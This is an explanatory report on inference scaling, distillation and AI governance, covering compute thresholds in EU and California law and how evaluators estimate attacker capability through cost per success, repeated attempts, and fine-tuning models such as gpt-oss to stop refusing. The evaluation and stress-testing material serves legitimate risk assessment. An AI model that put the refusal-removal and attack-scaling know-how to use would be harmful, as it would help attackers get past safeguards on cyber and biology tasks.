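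### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. It happens before release but is easy to confuse with inference scaling because a distilled reasoning model also writes long answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an early comparison of distillation with direct reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another on 800,000 examples from R1.

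| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 answers | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

A majority vote over 64 answers per problem closed about half of the gap between the first model's single-answer accuracy and the distilled model's. In this case, training on a stronger model's answers improved accuracy more than a 64-fold increase in inference did. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, and distillation requires a teacher model.

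DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and the models hardly improved on AIME. But a later run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of that model. Small models can therefore learn to reason without a teacher model, though this may depend on their earlier training.

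Distillation's advantage is not always large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result, in which the distilled model averaged 71.55 and the other averaged 58.45, with a similar experiment by the French company Mistral. In Mistral's experiment, a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 and one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.91.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite order. Among versions of the same Qwen2.5 32B model, DAPO, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6%, and DeepSeek's distilled version averaged 91.4%. With both scores above 90%, the test leaves little room for a difference. Another version trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. DeepSeek's result therefore shows that its own reinforcement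 learning fell short of distillation in early 2025, but it doesn't show that a small model always needs a teacher.

### How much distillation explains

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, though the exchanges were split among three companies. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the three companies' models.

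Lambert, who builds open models, thinks constant distillation from closed models probably explains a large part of how open ones keep up. He expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. In *How distillation is used today*, he adds that open-weight models are now good enough to distil from. A developer could do this without access to Claude or GPT, so blocking that access would do less to lengthen the lag.

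The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training on output from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on that output would learn programming and general knowledge but little about exploits.

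GLM-5.2 is a reason to doubt this, because it trails closed models by less in security than in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that its overall ability resembles that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its security ability that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If filters on closed models held back every open-weight developer, GLM-5.2 should also have trailed by more in security. Z.ai may have distilled less, or trained more on security tasks.

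Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence for further training as an explanation. It appears to use the same base as Kimi K3, and Moonshot says it received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Its launch lag on Raschka's index was 64 days, a month shorter than Kimi K3's, and a larger model can't be the reason. Moonshot could also have used distillation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of distillation and further training.

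### The leading open-weight models are very large

None of these lags is for a small model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips at eight bits per parameter, so the weights alone took up about 744 GB.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of the lag for a much smaller open-weight model. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The best open-weight models were six months behind on average under the same strict rule, which counts an open model as caught up only when its score is higher. The scores are too uncertain for the exact difference between the two lags to mean much.

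Large open-weight models can also help small ones improve, because anyone can use their answers as training data. DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen on R1's answers. The resulting model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it scored only 33.8% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o.

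## Toby Ord's argument about open weights and compute thresholds

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they still have to pay to run it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that inference scaling would raise this cost so much that open weights would matter less. He also argued that it would undermine the common regulatory approach of applying extra rules only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. His revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), is more cautious on both points.

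### Why the weights might matter less

Ord began with reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. The problem was in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and developers may have been running out of good text. Ord therefore considered a future in which pre-training hardly advances and better results come mainly from using perhaps 100 times as much inference on each task.

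A developer pays for extra pre-training once, but extra inference costs money on every task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord gave the example of a system that might have cost $1 an hour to run. If its developer reached the same ability by multiplying inference by 10,000, running it would cost $10,000 an hour.

Someone who downloads or steals the weights avoids the cost of training but not the cost of inference. If they use the model as widely as people use today's leading models, inference will make up most of their bill. The saving on training also shrinks over time. Ord estimated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, weights that cost $100 million to reproduce now would cost $25 million a year later.

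### Ten tasks and ten million tasks

How much this matters depends on how many tasks the user has. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and someone gets the weights for free. The table compares light inference, at 10 cents per task, with heavy inference, at $10 per task.

| Inference per task | Cost of ten tasks | Cost of ten million tasks | Training as a share of the full cost of ten million tasks |
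|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1 | $1 million | 99% |
| $10 | $100 | $100 million | 50% |

The free weights save the user $100 million in every case. For ten million tasks at 10 cents each, that is nearly the whole cost of the project. At $10 each, the user still has to pay $100 million for inference, and for a billion tasks at that price, the saving would be only 1% of the total. For ten tasks, however, heavy inference raises the bill from $1 to $100, which would deter almost nobody.

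In an appendix, Ord makes a similar comparison of computation. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens of training text and answers of 1,000 tokens. Inference then uses more total computation than pre-training after about 10 billion answers, or after 100 million if the answers are 100 times as long. These figures are somewhat low, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one.

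In the October version, Ord added a warning about misuse. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, so they can use a lot of inference on each, which makes more models good enough for that purpose. Ord had made a similar point about regulation in February, but had not applied it to open or stolen weights. He also weakened his main claims, now saying that inference scaling makes open weights only "somewhat" less important and complicates compute thresholds instead of breaking them.

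Without free weights, most lawful users could pay a developer for access instead of training their own model, so running the model themselves mainly saves them the developer's markup. The weights are worth far more to someone whose requests the developer would refuse.

### Gains built into the weights

Pre-training progress has since sped up again. In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models, measured on unseen code after pre-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. Improvement in the models' measured abilities did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree on why.

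A lower error doesn't prove that OpenAI used much more computation, since more efficient training would have the same effect. Either way, the improvement is in the weights, and anyone who obtained them would benefit without needing longer answers.

Ord also assumed that post-training, the later training stages that include reinforcement learning, would add little compared with inference at deployment. He cited xAI's Grok 4, which used about 10²⁶ operations for post-training and didn't seem to improve much as a result, but he called this evidence inconclusive. Data that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest larger gains from post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

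The difference is larger between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the models had about equal pre-training errors but scored 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Getting some of that 22-point gain still costs money on every question, because o3 writes out its reasoning before answering and GPT-4o doesn't.

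Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model writes many attempts at each practice problem. Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, to show how far the use of inference in training could go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network.

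After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Training had therefore brought the network alone to roughly professional level, but search during a game still added more than 2,000 points.

When a developer uses inference during training, it pays for that inference once, and everyone who later gets the weights benefits for free, which makes open weights more important. Ord calls the effects of inference during training more ambiguous than those of inference at deployment, and he noted in October 2025 that no lab had yet repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with language models. But a single round of training on a model's outputs can help a lot, as DeepSeek showed when it trained small Qwen models on R1's long solutions.

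### Cheaper tokens and rented chips

Ord expected inference prices to fall, and told 80,000 Hours that the speed of the fall would determine how quickly a new ability reached society. Prices fell very fast in 2026. At the rate Dichter found for one level of capability, a task that cost $10 in February would have cost about 18 cents by August, and ten million such tasks would have cost $1.8 million instead of $100 million. High inference costs can therefore delay use at scale, but perhaps only by months.

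Users can also rent the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Not all of the remaining hardware is for rent, and the leading labs' share may grow. But a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop someone from running an open-weight model on a few tasks.

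Ord points out that inference, unlike training, doesn't have to take place in one large data centre. Governments would therefore find it harder to control AI by monitoring data centres, requiring cloud companies to check their customers, or restricting chip exports. This makes his argument about weights less reassuring, because although heavy inference makes access to hardware more important, many companies can supply it.

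### Laws based on training computation

The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and uses 10²⁵ training operations as the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review explains that every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new one. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

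These thresholds depend on training computation being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Ord's rule of thumb, from earlier research, is that ten times as much inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. In February he expressed this as a formula, which is equivalent to

effective training = actual training × (increase in inference)^0.7.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. Its training compute would be below both legal thresholds, but it would have the abilities of a model above them. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the model would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and if it were 1, like one trained with 10²⁸.

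Real models often can't use that much inference. Ord acknowledges that gains tend to level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, although developers keep finding ways to postpone this. Earlier tests by Brown and colleagues support this caution, since 10,000 attempts at competitive programming problems did not improve the Pythia models' results. The formula is most plausible for tasks that have a reliable verifier and that the model already solves occasionally. Ord suggests OpenAI's deep research system, which builds on o3, as a possible real case. He thinks it may have outperformed a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations while remaining below that threshold itself.

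Better training can also let a model below a threshold match one above it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched GPT-5 on CAISI's benchmarks with perhaps a seventh of the training computation. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro's training computation was 3% below the EU threshold, which is too close to tell which side the model is on.

### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that more and more models could cross the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as computing advanced. But many leading models have stayed below it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification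 on Twitter reported in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so counting the inference Anthropic used in training wouldn't put these models over the threshold.

California's law probably still covers Anthropic as a company. The California Department of Technology's definition includes any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above it. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to new frontier models, so under that definition it wouldn't apply to a Claude model trained below the threshold, however capable it was.

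Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, which is a more serious problem for compute thresholds than the inference scaling Ord described. A weak model that uses 10,000 times the usual inference is expensive to run on every task and may stop improving. A model that reaches the same ability through more efficient training has neither disadvantage.

backslashN considers the figure very bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Those numbers are guesses, and another threefold improvement would bring the requirement well below the threshold.

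### Keeping, lowering or replacing the threshold

Ord himself gives two reasons to keep compute thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from inference scaling, so they will probably remain the most capable, and weaker models' gains eventually level off. Thresholds are also practical. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the current ones give the law a clear and narrow scope, though the definition could be better.

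California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A training compute threshold meets the first two criteria fairly well. It is less clear that it meets the third, because Kaplan says in Anthropic's disclosure that outside estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

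Adding deployment inference to the total would work less well. Nobody knows before training how much inference users will buy, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. Ord objected in February that such a rule would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. He suggested a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This threshold would cover DeepSeek V4-Pro, but Ord warns that it would make the rules more complex and the boundary less clear.

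Another option is to test models with a large inference budget. Ord writes that under existing law California couldn't do this but the EU could, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The EU's code of practice for these models already requires developers to take inference into account. The budget would have to be generous, since no model completed AISI's simulated network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

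OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pre-training error. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee calls this much better than relying on computation alone, because it would reflect gains in efficiency. But pre-training error would not capture gains from reinforcement learning and inference scaling, and GPT-4o and o3 would score about the same. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' abilities with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new systems.

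California may also extend its rules to models below the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for state standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

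## An attacker's inference budget and the risk from small models

If regulators judge models by testing them instead of by counting their training computation, someone has to decide how much inference each test may use. Evaluators usually choose a limit that keeps the test affordable, but an attacker is free to spend more. Ord pointed out that someone who needs only a few good results can afford a lot of inference on each.

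Suppose a small model has a 0.1% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, and an attempt costs 50 cents. An evaluator who makes 12 attempts has a 1.2% chance of seeing a success, so the reported score will almost certainly be zero. An attacker who spends $100 can make 200 attempts and has an 18% chance of at least one success, and one who spends $1,000 has an 86% chance.

The length of each run matters in the same way. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold in a risk assessment.

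### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting cost per success, or total cost divided by successes, alongside the success rate. It estimates what someone can expect to spend before an attempt works. If each attempt costs a, succeeds with probability p and costs a further c when it fails, the cost per success is

(a + (1 − p)c) / p.

| | Small model | Large model |
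|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $15 |
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Average attempts per success | 50 | 2.5 |
| Cost per success, failures free | $25 | $37.50 |
| Cost per success, each failure costs a further $5 | $270 | $45 |

When failures are free, the small model is cheaper, even though it fails 98% of the time. But it averages 49 failures per success, compared with 1.5 for the large model, so any cost per failure raises its total cost far more. In this example, the large model becomes cheaper once each failure costs more than about 26 cents.

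These are averages, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 149 attempts with the small model, which cost $74.50, or six with the large one, which cost $90.

An attacker working on a private copy of a program loses little when an attempt fails, but a failed attempt on a live system can alert the defenders or end the opportunity. Irregular notes that in such cases the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more than the average cost.

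The attacker also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. If a person has to check every attempt, at $1 each, the small model's cost per success rises from $25 to $75, while the large model's rises only from $37.50 to $40. If the check also wrongly accepts 5% of failures, only 29% of the small model's apparent successes are real, compared with 93% of the large model's.

If the small model can't do the task at all, no budget is enough, but a model that has never succeeded may only need more attempts. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success per attempt, p, is probably below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. The cost per success is therefore probably at least a third of what the evaluator spent. For example, a hundred failures at 50 cents each show only that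 a success probably costs more than about $17. To show that it costs more than $1,000, the evaluator would have to spend about $3,000 on that one task.

The 2% could also be an average over tasks the model always solves and tasks it never solves, as with one of Dragoi and colleagues' imaginary models. The cost per success would still be $25, so an attacker who will accept any of a large number of targets would be no worse off. But an attacker with one particular target would probably get nothing, however many attempts they paid for.

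### Some measured costs

Irregular reports that a leading model of late 2025 solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that both tasks count as practically solved because many attackers could afford these sums.

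The second figure is very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the sample, the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

The cost also depends on when the evaluator stops each run. On the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while failed ones often ran to the step limit. If every success had come within the first $10, stopping all runs at that point would have cut the cost per success from $965 to $240 or less.

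AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult challenges, the cost per success first falls as the budget per run grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests calculating the cost at several budgets to find the lowest. An evaluator who uses only one budget may overestimate what an attacker would have to pay.

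The costs in *Beyond Success Rate* show how close a cheap open-weight model can come to a closed one. Each model attempted each of 39 Cybench security challenges three times. The next table gives the total cost divided by the number of successful runs. The paper's own figures are three times as high because the paper divides the cost of all three runs by the number of challenges solved.

| Model | Spending limit per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
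|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 |

With the lower limit, V4 Flash had a slightly lower cost per success than GPT-5.5. Raising the limit added about 12 successful runs for $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each, so V4 Flash's later successes cost more than four times as much as its earlier ones. V4 Flash also averaged 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. On an isolated test machine those calls only use tokens, but on a monitored system they would give defenders more activity to notice.

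V4 Flash is cheap and open-weight, but it has 284 billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has only 35 billion, succeeded in 35.9% of its runs under the $2.10 limit.

### What $36 can add to a small model

Attackers can also improve a model before or between attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could gain this way with eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. They used Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and tested it mainly on 36 challenges from a security competition for high school students.

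The researchers allowed five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps per attempt, revising the prompt after a failure, training the model on its own successful runs, and having the model redesign its own workflow. The model could get feedback on whether it had succeeded, but no help from a stronger model or a human expert.

With one attempt and no improvements, the model solved an average of 58% of the challenges, or about 21 of 36. The best result within the budget was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or at least 29 challenges.

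Revising the prompt after each failure worked better than retrying with the same one, so a test that only repeats the same attempt can still understate the risk. Training on just 33 successful runs also improved results on new challenges. But more training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less, much as Yang found with a retrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The 40% figure compares a single attempt with a method that uses several, and any model that sometimes fails would gain something from extra attempts. The gains were largest when failed attempts had no penalty. If the attacker has only one chance, all the improvement must happen beforehand, which generally takes more computation. The study didn't test a larger model with the same $36 budget, so it shows how a small model's risk can grow but not whether the gap with frontier models narrows.

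Weak tests limited the gains from inference scaling in Stroebl's earlier work on programming, but this limit largely disappears in security tasks because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and that they show they have done so. Some of the seven earlier evaluations they compared allowed up to 30 attempts, but none revised prompts, trained the model on its own successes or refined the model's workflow. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei adds that measuring these gains could help courts decide whether a harmful modification was foreseeable.

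### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered a much richer attacker before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the 120-billion-parameter version to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology or security tasks. They didn't test the 20-billion-parameter version separately, because it was less capable.

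On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1. Its security scores were no higher than o3's, and neither model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework, and it reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss.

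The researchers set a dollar budget for training but not for inference. They ran the model at its highest reasoning effort and, in the security tests, counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

Using more computation to take a majority vote over many answers didn't improve the biology scores. This fits other evidence that extra computation helps little when a model lacks knowledge or can't check its answer. In security, having the model propose several next actions and choose among them added less than four points.

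The researchers fitted a curve to their results for repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. At an illustrative price of $1 per attempt, that would be $367 per challenge, and $1 million would cover about 2,700 challenges. At that price, an attacker who could pay for the training could also pay for the attempts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker working in isolation may be able to make this many attempts, but they expect the number to deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

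The estimate of 367 is itself uncertain. The fitted formula for the chance of success after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If α were 0.8, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 113 independent ones. The formula also approaches 100% as k grows, so it assumes that the model could eventually solve every challenge. If some are beyond it, the real number could be much higher than 367.

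Better software around the model could have the opposite effect. Many failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, not from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software and note that more elaborate systems had improved results elsewhere. Their finding is good evidence that expensive retraining didn't make gpt-oss dangerous by OpenAI's standard in 2025, but weaker evidence about what the same weights could do with a large inference budget and better software.

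### Testing up to a stated budget

One of the two studies assumed an attacker with $36 and the other assumed one with over a million dollars, so a useful assessment has to begin by specifying which attacker it concerns. An attacker's money determines how many tokens they can buy, their skill determines whether they can retrain the model or build software around it, and they can run out of time before they run out of money.

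In the example with a 0.1% success rate, $1,000 pays for 2,000 attempts. If each takes 20 minutes, one machine running them in sequence needs about four weeks. An attacker with one machine and one day could make 72 attempts and would have a 7% chance of success, however much money they had.

The evaluator can then measure success at rising budgets, such as $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per task. Comparing one long run with several shorter ones at each budget makes sense, because AISI found in its tests that the better choice varies by model and task. The results should include the cost per success and the number of tasks the model never solved.

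The most important result is whether the curve flattens before the attacker's budget. If it levels off at $10 and the attacker has $1,000, the remaining $990 adds little, so the final score is a reasonable estimate of what this attacker could do. If the curve is still rising at $1,000, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

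Such tests need not be expensive. AISI paid an average of about $10 for each of its 50-million-token security runs, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Tasks that need hundreds of attempts cost much more to test, and evaluators may have to extrapolate for those, as OpenAI did.

A rough calculation can show which small models are worth testing. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's computation needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. If the smaller model's tokens cost a fiftieth as much, it would be cheaper. The factor of 25 is an average, though, and larger models gain more from each token on hard tasks, so the calculation can't replace a test.

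Evaluators also need to retest as prices fall, unless the curve has already flattened. If each doubling of the budget adds 3 percentage points, a tenfold fall in price adds about 10 points with no change to the model, because the attacker can buy ten times as many tokens for the same money. Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. It also recommends a safety margin, because attackers may use better agents than evaluators do.

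### What the EU code and developers require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains much of this approach. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation, or drawing out the full range of a model's abilities during testing. They must at least match what relevant attackers could get from the model, for example by adapting test-time compute, tools and fine-tuning.

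The code also requires computing budgets large enough for long, parallel and repeated runs, but gives no figure. If more inference compute materially changes a model's capabilities, the company may have to update its risk report. The glossary describes a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to try to steal a model. Evaluators could use the same group to set a budget for misuse tests.

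Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign.

Most small models fall outside these rules. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They explain that systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small model well behind the frontier may not meet that definition, even if a patient attacker could use it to do serious harm.

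The code has lighter requirements even for some of the models it covers, if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on general and risk-specific benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The company then doesn't have to arrange independent outside testing.

Benchmark scores alone could be misleading. In the cost example, the small model scores 2% and the large one 40%, so the small model would appear safer, but it costs less per success when failures are free. The code also requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher. A model being much cheaper could count as such grounds, but only if the company measures cost.

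Developers' practices vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reviewed eight developers' models against the code. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in security tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A result over five attempts is better than a single score, but it is little help in estimating what an attacker could achieve with 500.

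OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. The assessment could reasonably also include the amount of inference an attacker could buy, since buying inference requires less skill than retraining.

Outside review can help, but its scope limits what reviewers can recommend. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, which would rule out a very long series of tests.

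In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against computation. He also called on developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of inference.

### If attackers already have something as good

One objection to this testing is that withholding a small model makes little difference if attackers can already use another that is just as capable. Wallace and colleagues gave this argument considerable weight. On most of their biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. In the version of their paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, they conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

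By similar reasoning, the EU code exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable open-weight model is already available. Guarding the weaker model's weights against theft would then achieve little.

The argument is sound when the same attacker can actually use the alternative, but a closed model may refuse to help. On Cybench, Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106, while DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, though other changes may have contributed. A weaker open-weight model can therefore give an unvetted person help that a stronger closed model would refuse.

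If a new model is no more capable than existing ones but reduces the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, many more people can afford to attack. Irregular counts this as a real change in risk. A small model is most likely to change the risk in this way, and a comparison of scores won't show it. Evaluators should therefore test both models at the same cost as well as with the same number of attempts.

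A series of small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new release scores 3 points higher than the best available open-weight model, no single release looks important, but after ten releases attackers have a model that scores 30 points higher than the one they started with. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In their 2025 tests, gpt-oss couldn't complete even the easier simulated networks without hints. About a year later, the far larger open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network once. Evaluators can track this progress by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, as well as with the best available open-weight model.
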